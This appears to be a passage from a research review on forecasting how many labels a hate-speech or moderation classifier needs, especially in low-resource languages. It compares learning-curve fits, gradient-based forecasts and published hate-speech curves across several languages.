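- Peaking is a temporary setback. The score rises, falls for a while and then rises again. The name refers to the error, which peaks where the score is lowest. It occurred in 4.4% of curves. A pilot that ends during the fall makes the classifier look worse than it will become.
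- In dipping, the score falls and does not recover within the data available. This occurred in 7.1% of curves, although some might have recovered with more examples. A team relying on an earlier, rising part of the curve would pay for labels that make the classifier worse.
- Sudden improvements, which researchers had studied mostly in theory, also occurred in these real datasets.

Peaking is the best understood of these. Linear discriminant analysis, a method that separates categories with straight boundaries, performs worst when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of measurements per example. Many language models turn each post into a list of 768 or 1,024 numbers, so a team that trained this kind of classifier on those lists might see its score fall at around that many labels, which a small project could easily collect.

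The choice of classifier made a large difference:

| Classifier | Share of curves with irregularities |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Linear support vector machine | 5.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

The statistical test could produce up to 5% false alarms, so the first four rates may be mostly noise. That is fairly good news for simple text classifiers, such as the linear support vector machine that Vangala and colleagues used for their African-language curves. The neural network's rate is more worrying, but putting all its measurements on a common scale removed most of the irregularities. Yan and colleagues also left each classifier at its default settings, and don't know how many irregularities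 would remain after tuning.

Yan and colleagues fitted a four-parameter power law to the curves, and the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for curves that fell at some point as for curves that did not. They measured the error on the same points they had used for fitting, which is an easier test than forecasting. None of their classifiers was a fine-tuned language model, so the 14% figure can't be applied directly to an oversight classifier built on XLM-R.

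### Why the results differ

With pilots of 10% of the data, Chang and colleagues had an average error of 0.9 points, while Mahmood and colleagues' power law was off by 24 points on ImageNet. Part of the difference comes from the range over which they tested their forecasts. Chang and colleagues checked theirs between 55% and 100% of the data, where the training set less than doubles, so their curves had to get the height of that stretch right. Mahmood and colleagues checked theirs from just above the pilot to the full dataset, and their power law had no upper limit.

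Larger pilots do help within a given dataset. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with more data, the power law's average error fell from 9.2 points with a few images per category to 3.2 with 30% of the dataset and 1.4 with half of it. Having a larger share of the data also shortens the extrapolation. A team that already has half the labels only needs to forecast performance at twice its current number, while a team with 50 labels that is considering 5,000 has to forecast at 100 times its current number.

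The dataset matters at least as much. With 10% pilots, the power law's typical error was 39 points for the small photographs in CIFAR10 and 3 points for the overhead maps, although the map pilot had fewer images. The comparison is rough because the two tasks use different scores, but it shows why an average error from film reviews or photographs is a poor guide to the error on hateful posts in a new language.

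The largest disagreements come from the difference between predicting a score and predicting a label count. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, got optimistic results when they forecast scores for chest X-ray models. The score was ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The average forecast error fell quickly until the pilot had about 50 to 100 positive cases. With five negative cases added for each positive one, that is 300 to 600 labels.

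They also used curves fitted to small pilots to estimate how many positive cases each model needed to reach 0.90. The estimates ranged from 8 to more than a million, depending on the condition and the model. They did not check these estimates against hidden labels, and at least one looks doubtful. For partly collapsed lungs, one model's curve reached 0.90 at 67 positive cases, but the model scored only 0.81 when trained on all the available cases. Their tests support using a small pilot to predict a score, but not to decide how many labels to collect.

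### Recent tests on text classifiers

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure learning curves for the kind of model a moderation team might deploy. Few of them withhold some labels to test a forecast. Je and Raffel test predictions for fine-tuned language models, but derive them from the models' gradients instead of a fitted curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that only 39% of trends were close to linear, but they predicted task performance from pretraining loss, not from the number of labels.

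Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fitted a curve to the scores of a classifier for customer messages, such as requests that must reach the right department. A language model wrote all 2,818 training examples and their labels. The fitted ceiling was 99.9%, with a 95% interval from 97.8% to 100%. But a second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. This suggests that no classifier could reliably score much above 97% on them, so the whole interval was probably too high.

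Like the standard intervals described earlier, this one did not account for the possibility that the formula was wrong. When Khan and Misri fixed the ceiling at 94%, 96% or 98%, the curve fitted almost equally well each time, but a 95% target would be impossible with a 94% ceiling and achievable with the other two. The fit also implied that doubling the data would add two points, although adding the last 710 examples had lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

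Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, recorded a forecast in a private repository before fine-tuning the study's two main models, and published it later. The models sorted one person's Italian and English emails by type, and Lucca predicted that accuracy gains would drop below one point per 100 labels at 300 to 400 labels. This came true for the smaller model, whose accuracy was 77.8% with 300 labels and 78.5% with 400, but fell to 74.1% with all 587. The larger model was trained on too few dataset sizes to test the prediction. Lucca's four other predictions failed.

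The fall might be an example of dipping or just noise. The test set had only 135 emails, so the difference between 78.5% and 74.1% is about six emails. Lucca also made the forecast before either model had any fine-tuned scores, so this is a fair test of an informed guess on one inbox, not of extrapolation from a pilot.

Vangala and colleagues fitted power laws to measured curves for news topics and sentiment in African languages, but they used the whole of each curve, which left no data to test a forecast. No published test appears to have held out safety labels in a low-resource language and checked a forecast against them. The evidence for these forecasts comes from other kinds of data, other languages, or both.

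*MUTEX* (2026) already provides data for such a test. It reports a learning curve for a model based on XLM-R that marks the toxic words in Urdu text. The model's F1 was 53.5% with 2,868 labelled examples and over 54% with 5,737. The next 2,868 examples added 3.3 points, the largest gain on the curve, and the last 2,868 added 0.7. The paper describes the curve as logarithmic with diminishing returns, but the largest gain on such a curve would come first. A team forecasting at 5,737 labels would have done so just before the steepest part of the curve.

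## Forecasts from a few dozen labels

Fitting a learning curve takes several training runs and usually at least a hundred labels. A team could instead compare its new task with tasks whose full curves researchers have already measured. This comparison requires a measurement that separates tasks a model learns quickly from tasks it learns slowly, and Je and Raffel propose one that needs only 32 labels.

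### What the method measures

The measurement uses gradients. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The gradient for one labelled example lists, for each weight, how the model's error on that example would change if the weight rose slightly. These entries determine which way training moves each weight.

Cosine similarity shows whether two gradients, g₁ and g₂, point the same way:

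cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

The top line multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. Dividing by the gradients' lengths leaves only their directions. The result is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. When two gradients point in similar directions, learning from one example also reduces the error on the other, so a few labels should reduce the error on many examples. When they don't, the model has to learn each kind of example more or less separately.

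The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and record its confidence in each answer, meaning the average probability it gives to the words or word pieces in that answer.
2. Take the least confident 10%, choose 32 of them at random and label them.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity for all 496 pairs and take the median, which Je and Raffel call CoS-Low.
4. Convert CoS-Low into a predicted area under the learning curve, using a straight line fitted to tasks with known curves.
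5. Draw a curve with that area and read off the number of labels for the target.

The area, or AUC, summarizes how quickly the model learns. It is not the ROC-AUC of the chest X-ray models. The vertical axis is the scale described earlier, with the untrained score at 0 and human level at 1. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, with one label at 0 and 5,000 labels at 1, so the halfway point is only about 71 labels. An area near 1 means the model needs very few labels.

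### From the area to a label count

The forecast curve is

f(n) = n^p, with p = (1 − AUC)/AUC.

Here n is the position on the logarithmic axis, not the number of labels. The area under n^p between 0 and 1 is 1/(p + 1), so this choice of p makes the area equal to the predicted AUC.

Suppose CoS-Low is 0.20 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the team wants to get 80% of the way from the untrained score to human level. If those scores are 0.50 and 0.90, the target is 0.82. Using the coefficients for Llama, the calculation is:

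- AUC = 0.545 × 0.20 + 0.310 = 0.419
- p = 0.581 ÷ 0.419 = 1.387
- position on the axis = 0.80^(1/1.387) = 0.851
- labels = 5,000^0.851, or about 1,400

Someone who misread 0.851 as a fraction of the 5,000 labels would order more than 4,200. On the same curve, it takes about 175 labels to get halfway to human level and about 3,700 to get 95% of the way.

Besides the 32 labels, the forecast requires the model's untrained score and a human score. The team needs both to express a target, such as a macro-F1 of 0.75, as a fraction of the gap between them. Measuring the untrained score requires a test set in the target language, and measuring the human score requires several people to label the same examples.

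### The test on 30 tasks

Je and Raffel left out each of their 30 tasks in turn, fitted the straight line to the other 29 and predicted the area for the task left out. CoS-Low had a rank correlation of 0.675 with the measured areas, where 1 would mean it put the tasks in exactly the right order. The average error in the predicted area was 0.086.

The paper's simplest baseline assumes no improvement until all 5,000 labels are in, and has an error of 0.391. A stronger baseline, guessing the average area of the other 29 tasks, has an error of about 0.13, going by the areas listed in the paper. CoS-Low's error is about a third lower than that. The paper's three other measurements (the size of the gradients, the model's confidence, and cosine similarity among randomly chosen examples) had errors of 0.124 to 0.133, so they did little or no better than guessing the average.

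In the worked example, an error of 0.086 in the area would move the forecast from 1,400 labels to about 880 or 2,000. A team could plan around that range, but 0.086 is an average, so the error could be larger, and the range holds only if the curve has the right shape.

Je and Raffel also compared three ways of choosing how many examples to label. A team can label all 5,000 at once. It can work upwards through 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 labels, retraining each time until it reaches the target. Or it can start with the forecast number and continue upwards only if that misses the target. The table gives averages across the tasks.

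| Target, as share of the way to human level | All at once: wasted labels | Step by step: extra training runs | Forecast first: wasted labels | Forecast first: extra training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,860 | 3 | 219 | 1 |
| 80% | 3,209 | 4 | 748 | 1 |
| 90% | 2,602 | 5 | 701 | 1 |
| 95% | 1,699 | 5 | 1,115 | 1 |

Labelling everything at once needs no extra training runs, while labelling step by step wastes no labels. The second result holds only because the number of labels required is assumed to be one of the seven sizes.

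For the 95% target, the forecast wastes 1,115 labels to avoid four training runs, or about 280 labels per run. That is worthwhile if training is expensive, but at 50 hateful posts a day, 280 labels take one person more than a week, and retraining a small classifier will often cost less. A moderation team whose annotators stay available would probably do better to label in steps. The forecast is more useful to a team that must give a figure in advance, for example in a grant application.

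### Where the forecast breaks down

The line that converts CoS-Low into an area differs by model. Its slope is 0.545 for Llama, 0.797 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.526 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Using Mistral's line by mistake in the worked example would cut the forecast from 1,400 labels to about 820. Calibrating a new model the same way requires fine-tuning it on 30 tasks at seven sizes, or 210 training runs. The line can then be reused on new tasks. Llama's line had an average error of 0.109 on ten further tasks.

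Je and Raffel tested only models that write out their answers. A classifier built on XLM-R has an extra layer that starts with random weights, so its confidence and gradients mean little until that layer is trained. A team could start from a classifier already trained in English but would have to do the calibration itself.

The line is also inaccurate for the slowest tasks. If the gradients are completely unrelated, CoS-Low is zero and the line predicts an area of 0.31 for Llama. Seven of the 30 tasks had smaller areas. For such a task, the line will forecast too few labels unless the gradients oppose one another.

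A more serious problem is that every forecast curve reaches human level at 5,000 labels. On MMLU and MedMCQA, two broad exam-style tests, the model stayed below about 75% of human level even with 10,000 labels. Je and Raffel found larger errors in the forecast label counts for such tasks.

The same thing happens with ToxicChat, the one moderation task among the 30, which asks whether prompts to a chatbot are toxic. The model's accuracy was 88% before fine-tuning and peaked at 97%, while the assumed maximum was 100%. Even with the measured area of 0.489, the formula gives about 2,200 labels for a target 90% of the way to the maximum, which is 98.8% accuracy, and the model never reached that. The method also forecasts accuracy here, which can be high even if the model misses most of a rare category.

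### A language the model barely knows

The 30 tasks are in English, so they provide no direct evidence about low-resource languages. The most obvious concern is the formula's assumption that a model reaches human level at 5,000 labels. A model that has seen little Somali may level off well below a Somali speaker.

Choosing examples by confidence could go wrong too. Low confidence often marks a hard case in English, but in a language the model handles poorly, it might instead mark an unusual spelling or a word that wasn't in the training data. The method's accuracy depends on the choice of examples. When Je and Raffel drew the 32 examples from the least confident 70% instead of the least confident 10%, the error rose to 0.128, about the same as guessing the average.

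The gradients might also agree because, early in training, many examples teach the model the same easy things, such as the answer format or the most common category. Average CoS-Low fell from 0.210 to 0.108 after training on 50 examples, which suggests that much of the initial agreement comes from things the model learns almost immediately. In an unfamiliar language, the model could learn these quickly but learn the vocabulary slowly, so the forecast would be too low. The forecast could also be too high if the model breaks unfamiliar words into fragments and the gradients look unrelated.

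Recalibrating on tasks in the target language would address some of this, but a low-resource language is unlikely to have 30 tasks with thousands of labels each.

### Predicting from features of the language

Other methods compare languages instead of tasks. Most predict which language to borrow training data from or what score a model will get, but not how many labels it needs.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, trained LangRank, a program that ranks source languages for a given target language. Its inputs include the size of each dataset, the share of words two datasets have in common, and the distances between languages in geography, ancestry, grammar and sound. On a scale where 100 means the top three languages are in the right order, LangRank scored 65 for parsing sentences and 29 for tagging parts of speech. The best single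 input scored 52 for parsing and 16 for tagging. Rice, Marashian and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture*, found that shared words, variety of vocabulary and ancestry were still among the best inputs when they used pretrained multilingual models for part-of-speech tagging.

A ranking is less reliable for languages missing from the earlier experiments. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) used 387 grammatical and other structural features to predict how much pretraining on one language helps another. Across 24 languages, predicted and measured values had a correlation of 0.705 when one language in a pair was new to the predictor, and about 0.41 when both were.

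Predicting an actual score is harder than ranking. In *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models*, Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues (2021) tried to predict XLM-R's scores in languages left out of the predictor's training data. For part-of-speech tagging, the predictor's average error was 11.5 points, compared with 11.6 for guessing the mean score. For finding names in text, it was slightly worse than guessing the mean. But in a second set of experiments, the predictor picked the better of two mixtures of training data for a new language at least 90% of the time.

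Published results contain some of the missing information. In *Litmus (Re)Agent* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents read research papers and estimated scores that the papers did not report. Their average error was 10.3 points out of 100, compared with about 16 for the same model, GPT-4.1, without tools. A current model might do better. However, the agents predicted scores, not the number of labels needed.

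A predictor that takes the number of training examples as an input can produce a learning curve. Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, tried this for machine translation, training on results from other language pairs. On a quality score that usually runs from 1 to 40, the typical error across dataset sizes was 1.8 points for Turkish to English and 10 points for Portuguese to English. They attribute the larger error to a lack of similar results, since only two other experiments in their records had scored as high as 34. A forecast for Somali hate speech would have the same problem because there are few comparable learning curves to train on.

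*LITMUS Predictor*, a planning tool presented by Srinivasan, Kholkar and colleagues in 2022, comes closest to forecasting label counts. The user enters a total number of labels and the languages in which more can be collected. The tool searches for ways to divide the total among those languages and suggests the one with the best predicted scores, either on average or for the lowest-scoring language. It covers part-of-speech tagging, finding names, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The developers argue that the plans work because the tool correctly predicts trends across languages, but they report no test of the plans themselves.

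The tool divides a preset budget. A team could raise the budget until the predicted score reached its target, but the predicted score would then have to be accurate. For languages without labelled data, predictions were off by an average of 4.6 to 9.9 points, depending on the task. In the earlier curve-fitting example, a one-point error changed the label count by about half.

Ahuja, Choudhury and Dandapat (2022), in *On the Economics of Multilingual Few-shot Learning*, did produce formulas that can be solved for a label count, in a study of question answering in eight languages. They modelled the score as

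score = z + b·T^β + c·M^γ,

where z is the score after training on English alone, T is the number of machine-translated examples and M is the number of examples that people labelled. The last term is about 1.1·M^0.37 for Swahili and 12·M^0.15 for Telugu. On those curves, gaining 20 points from human labels alone takes roughly 2,500 labels in Swahili and about 30 in Telugu, with the same model and task. Differences between the two datasets may explain part of the gap.

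Ahuja and colleagues fitted these formulas by training models in 3,080 configurations on data that people had already labelled in each language. They left predicting the curves in advance from language features to future work. It is not safe to borrow a figure from a related language instead. Vangala and colleagues, classifying news topics, needed 200 labels in chiShona and 800 in isiXhosa to reach 95% of the full-data score, although both are Bantu languages.

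## Learning curves measured in the target languages

A team can look at learning curves that researchers have measured with labels in the target language, instead of borrowing a label count from a different language. The widest set of curves covers African languages, but the tasks are classifying news topics and sentiment. The most detailed curves for hate speech date from 2022 and come from languages with plenty of digital text, such as Spanish and Italian.

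### News topics and sentiment in African languages

Vangala and colleagues used two public benchmarks. MasakhaNEWS contains news articles in 16 languages, including English and French, sorted into four to seven topics. AfriSenti contains tweets in 12 languages with three sentiment labels. The training sets range from 608 to 3,309 articles in MasakhaNEWS and from 804 to 14,172 tweets in AfriSenti.

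They used a simple classifier, a linear support vector machine that counts strings of two to five characters within words and gives more weight to strings that appear in few texts. It has no pretraining and processes Latin, Arabic and Ge'ez scripts the same way. They trained it on 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels, with three random samples at each size, and on the full training set. They also trained pooled versions that added the other languages' full training sets. Pooling raised the average macro-F1 for news by 0.20 with 25 target-language labels but by almost nothing with 800, and it often lowered the score with the full target-language training set.

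The samples kept the categories in the same proportions as the full training set. A team starting a real pilot can't do this, because it doesn't know an example's category until someone labels it. Its curve would probably be rougher, especially at 25 or 50 labels.

On news, the classifier reached an average of 72% of its full-data score with 100 labels and 90% with 400. On sentiment, it reached 63% and 78%.

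Vangala and colleagues use n95 for the number of labels needed to reach 95% of the full-data score. The measured n95 is the smallest tested number of labels whose average score reaches that level. The fitted n95 is the number of labels at which an inverse power law, fitted to the learning curve, reaches it.

| Language and task | Full training set | Full-data macro-F1 | Measured n95 | Fitted n95 |
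|---|---|---|---|---|
| chiShona, news | 1,288 | 0.94 | 200 | 101 |
| Amharic, news | 1,311 | 0.92 | 400 | 181 |
| Hausa, news | 2,219 | 0.88 | 400 | 427 |
| isiXhosa, news | 1,032 | 0.87 | 800 | 936 |
| Oromo, news | 1,128 | 0.81 | 1,128 | 1,463 |
| Xitsonga, sentiment | 804 | 0.49 | 800 | 701 |
| Kinyarwanda, sentiment | 3,302 | 0.62 | 3,302 | 1,372 |
| Hausa, sentiment | 14,172 | 0.76 | 14,172 | 5,725 |
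| Amharic, sentiment | 5,984 | 0.40 | 5,984 | 8,173 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the spacing of the tested sizes. In chiShona, the classifier reached 94.9% of its full-data score with 100 labels, so the measured n95 is 200, the next size tested, although the true figure is probably close to 100. For news, the median n95 is 800 when measured and 575 when fitted, which is consistent if the typical classifier reaches 95% of its full-data score between 400 and 800 labels.

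The fitted curve matches the Oromo results poorly. The classifier reached its full-data score with all 1,128 labels, but the curve doesn't reach even 95% of that score until 1,463. At 1,128 labels, the curve must therefore be at least 0.04 too low.

The sentiment figures are much less certain. The measured n95 is the full training set in 11 of the 12 languages, and 800 of 804 tweets in the other, Xitsonga. Vangala and colleagues conclude that the 11 curves were still rising at full size, but they tested no sizes between 800 labels and the full set, a gap of more than 13,000 labels for Hausa. The results therefore show that 800 labels were too few in those 11 languages, but they don't show whether the last few thousand still helped. The median fitted n95, about 2,300 labels, falls in this untested range.

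The n95 for sentiment also depends on how many labelled tweets the dataset contains. Across the 12 languages, the rank correlation between training set size and fitted n95 is 0.91, whereas for news it is close to zero. If a curve is still rising, a larger dataset ends at a higher score, and reaching 95% of that score takes more labels. The Hausa figure of 5,725 would probably have been lower if the dataset had contained only 2,000 tweets. It is therefore safer to conclude only that sentiment needs more labels than news, and not to rely on the exact ratio.

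### The Amharic label shift

The Amharic sentiment classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.09 with 100 labels, 0.18 with 400 and 0.40 with all 5,984. The scores are low in large part because the training and test sets contain different mixes of categories. Neutral tweets make up 52% of the training set, while negative tweets make up 67% of the test set. With few labels, the classifier mostly learns to predict "neutral", which is usually wrong on the test set. Predicting "negative" for every tweet would score about 0.27, better than the classifier trained on 400 labels.

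The shift also makes some other classifiers look better than they are. A classifier trained only on Xitsonga closed 74% of the gap between guessing the most common category and using the Amharic classifier. It did so largely by labeling most Amharic tweets negative.

A moderation team could create the same problem by collecting training posts with keywords and test posts from ordinary traffic. The start of its learning curve would then reflect both the mismatch and the difficulty of the task, and fitting a formula could not separate the two. The team could spot the problem before fitting a curve by comparing the share of each category in the two sets.

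Checking the learning curve takes very little compute with a classifier this simple. Vangala and colleagues produced all their results in about two and a half hours on two processor cores. A team could retrain at every training-set size each time a new batch of labels arrives.

### Hate speech in five languages

*Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (Röttger, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) reports learning curves for the kind of text an oversight classifier has to judge. The data were tweets in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian that annotators had labelled as hateful or not. Hateful tweets made up 12% of the Hindi dataset, 23% of the Arabic, 32% of the Portuguese, and 42% of both the Spanish and the Italian.

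In each language, the researchers drew random training sets of 12 sizes between 10 and 2,000 tweets, half of them no larger than 100. They repeated the draw ten times at each size and averaged the scores. They compared a model pretrained on the target language with XLM-T, a version of XLM-R also trained on 198 million tweets in over 30 languages. They also tried training XLM-T on 20,000 English posts before training it on the target-language tweets, and repeated this with three different English datasets. In total, they trained 3,000 classifiers.

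The table shows macro-F1 for XLM-T on held-out tweets, with and without initial training on one of the English datasets, a collection of ordinary tweets.

| Language | 20 labels | 200 labels | 2,000 labels | English first, 20 labels | English first, 200 labels | English first, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
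| Hindi | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Italian | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Most of the improvement came within the first 200 labels. In Italian, going from 20 to 200 labels raised the score by 0.30, and the next 1,800 added 0.08. Spanish kept improving for longer, gaining 0.11 after 200 labels. On a suite of hand-built test cases, the Hindi and Arabic classifiers became worse with more labels, so these gains apply only to tweets from the same source.

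Without English training, some of the curves are flat at first. XLM-T scored 0.47 in Hindi at every size from 10 to 300 labels, the same score as a classifier that never flags anything. It reached 0.54 with 500. The Arabic score stayed at 0.42 or 0.43 up to 50 labels, then rose from 0.49 with 100 labels to 0.69 with 200. A team that stopped its Arabic pilot at 50 labels might have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task, even though 150 more labels would have produced most of the gain. An inverse power law can't describe this kind of curve, because a power law's gains are largest at the start.

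*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) tested 50, 200 and 500 labels in English, French and Arabic and found a similar problem. With 50 and 200 English labels, a classifier trained from a cold start put every post in the most common category in all three repetitions. The classifiers reliably avoided this failure in all three languages only with 500 labels. English was the least stable of the three, so having more text in a language does not guarantee that a small pilot will work.

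The counts in the hate-speech experiment also leave out some labels. Röttger and colleagues trained each classifier for five passes through its data and kept the version that scored best on a development set of 500 labelled tweets, or 300 in Arabic. A Spanish score listed under 20 labels therefore relied on 520, not counting the 2,000 used for testing. The researchers acknowledge that these sets add to the cost and to the risk of harm to annotators. A team with only 20 labels could not have chosen the best version this way.

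### The value of starting from English

English training saved more target-language labels at low scores than at high ones. With 20 Spanish labels, XLM-T reached 0.66 after training on the most useful English dataset, which contained posts that annotators had written to be difficult for classifiers. The model pretrained on Spanish needed 100 labels to reach the same score. In Portuguese, XLM-T with the same English training and 100 labels matched the Portuguese model with 300.

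The advantage of English training was gone by 500 labels, when the Spanish model reached 0.80 and XLM-T with English training had 0.78. The English-trained model passed 0.80 only in the test with 1,000 labels. A team that chose between them after a pilot of 50 labels would have picked the English-trained model, which scored 0.70 against 0.59, and would then have needed more labels to reach 0.80 than the Spanish model did.

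The best English dataset also varied by target language. The difficult posts helped most in Spanish, while the ordinary tweets generally did best in the other four languages when labels were scarce. Since the English labels already exist, a team can try several datasets without asking anyone to read more harmful text, but it still needs enough target-language test labels to tell which works best.

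### Testing the logarithmic fit

Röttger and colleagues fitted a logarithm to each curve. For the model pretrained on Spanish, the result was

F(N) = 0.2879 + 0.0792·ln N.

This formula explains 92% of the variation in the scores, a fit the paper calls near-perfect. It implies that every doubling of the labels adds about 0.055 to the score. The measured gain was 0.06 from 100 to 200 labels, but only 0.01 from 1,000 to 2,000.

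The table shows the published formula and a harder test. The last column comes from fitting a logarithm only to the average scores for 10 to 200 labels, as a team might do after a pilot with 200 labels.

| Spanish labels | Measured score | Published fit to all sizes | Fit to 10–200 labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
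| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The published formula reaches a score of 0.84 at about 1,065 labels, whereas the measured average first reached it at 2,000, the next size tested after 1,000. The formula fitted to the pilot reaches 0.84 at about 790 labels. It predicts the score at 500 labels very well, but at ten times the pilot size its prediction is 0.08 too high.

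An inverse power law through the scores at 50, 100 and 200 labels does better. It predicts a score of 0.86 at 2,000 labels and puts the number of labels needed for 0.84 at about 1,240. But its ceiling is 1.08, which is an impossible score, and the estimate is sensitive to rounding in the published scores. Both formulas would have led the team to order too few labels.

The published formulas for the Hindi, Arabic and Italian monolingual models appear to be listed under the wrong languages. The formula listed for Hindi gives 0.76 at 2,000 labels, but the Hindi model scored 0.60. The scores make more sense if the row marked Hindi belongs to Arabic, the row marked Arabic to Italian, and the row marked Italian to Hindi. The paper's appendix repeats the same rows. A team using the Hindi row as printed would expect a score of 0.70 after about 730 labels, but the real classifier never came close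 to that score.

### Repeating the hate-speech curves

Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, repeated the experiment with 20, 200 and 2,000 labels, again training ten classifiers at each size. Their scores on held-out tweets averaged two points lower, and the gains from adding labels shrank in the same way.

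The differences were larger than that average at 200 labels. Without English training, XLM-T scored 0.52 in Portuguese, compared with 0.67 in the original experiment, and 0.55 in Arabic, compared with 0.69. The original curves were rising steeply at this size, so a small delay in learning could produce a large difference in the score. With English training first, the two experiments never differed by more than 0.03 at 200 labels. Starting from English may therefore make a small pilot more reliable as well as more accurate.

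Goldzycher and colleagues also tried first training the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then having them detect hate speech by judging whether a post supports the statement "This text is hate speech." This usually worked better than training on target-language labels alone, but training first on English hate speech worked better still. Combining the two methods helped slightly with zero or 20 target-language labels, but had no general benefit with more.

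*Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) extended the curves to German, French and Turkish. It used XLM-T and the same 12 sizes, with five random draws instead of ten. The scores below are macro-F1 with target-language labels alone.

| Language | 20 labels | 50 labels | 200 labels | 500 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
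| Turkish | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| German | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| French | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In Turkish, 50 labels were enough to reach the target of 0.70, while German needed between 500 and 2,000. French never reached it. The model and the training method were the same, so the differences come from the languages, the datasets or both. The German dataset came from a project that collected deliberately difficult examples. Ghorbanpour and colleagues list only 0.94% of posts in the French dataset as hateful, so a random set of 2,000 would contain about 19 hateful posts.

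They also tested whether similar posts from other languages could replace some target-language labels. For each target-language post, they searched a pool of about 266,000 labelled posts for the closest matches. With 20 Hindi labels and 2,000 retrieved posts, XLM-T scored 0.54, slightly better than with 200 Hindi labels alone.

Some of their results suggest that five draws are too few for a smooth curve. Adding 20 retrieved posts to 2,000 German ones raised the score from 0.74 to 0.79, while doing the same in Italian lowered it from 0.76 to 0.69. Unstable training is a more likely explanation for such large and opposite effects than a 1% increase in training data. An error of that size at one point could badly distort a fitted curve.

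### Why the count ranges from dozens to thousands

Learning curves vary by task, partly because some categories have clearer vocabulary than others. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) measured curves for ten tasks that each involved identifying a diagnosis from clinical documents. In every task, 600 documents were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with 10,000, though 100 to 300 often fell short. With one outlier excluded, maximum accuracy was about 0.04 higher for each additional 100 words that strongly predicted the diagnosis, and about 0.02 lower for each additional 100 noisy words.

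News topics probably resemble the easier clinical tasks, because an article about football contains many words that are rare in articles about health. Short tweets offer fewer clues, and the same insult can be hateful or friendly depending on the speaker. Finding the exact toxic words is harder still. *MUTEX*, the Urdu model described earlier, scored poorly after training on nearly 3,000 examples, even though toxic and harmless texts were almost equally common.

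The starting model can change the number of labels needed by a factor of ten. Vangala and colleagues compare their news results with an earlier experiment on the same benchmark, in which a large pretrained model reached about 93% of its full-data performance with ten examples per topic, or 40 labels across four topics. Their own classifier needed about 400 labels to reach 90%, but it runs on a laptop, while the pretrained model needs a graphics processor.

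For hateful and abusive tweets in African languages, Muhammad and colleagues report only the end points of the learning curve: GPT-4o prompted with 20 examples, and models fine-tuned on each language's full training set. The fine-tuned models had the higher macro-F1 in 11 of 15 languages. In Hausa, the fine-tuned model scored 0.82 and GPT-4o scored 0.59, so thousands of labels clearly helped. In Yorùbá, GPT-4o scored 0.71 and the fine-tuned model 0.57, mostly because GPT-4o was much better at recognizing hateful tweets. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might outscore the fine-tuned models in more languages. A team should therefore test a prompted model before ordering thousands of training labels, although the test also requires labels.

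A language model can also supply the first training labels. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, tested this in English by moving a classifier from one hate-speech dataset to another. With 200 human labels alone, the average ROC-AUC, the ranking score described earlier for chest X-rays, was 0.77. Adding the more confident labels from LLaMA-3, a model with 8 billion parameters, raised it to 0.87. With 1,000 human labels and none from LLaMA-3, it was 0.85.

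By 2,000 human labels, the advantage had shrunk to less than 0.01. Depending on the pair of datasets, 200 to 800 human labels combined with machine labels were enough to beat the best method that used no human labels. Shubeli and colleagues chose the best combination after seeing the test scores, so those figures are somewhat optimistic. On one dataset's official test set, the combination they tried did not beat LLaMA-3 even with 2,000 human labels.

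The benefit in a low-resource language would depend on how well the language model handles that language. When Shubeli and colleagues used a much weaker model to supply labels, the gain with 200 human labels fell from 0.10 to 0.03, and the gain with 2,000 disappeared. Even LLaMA-3's high-confidence labels were wrong for 7% to 35% of posts, depending on the dataset.

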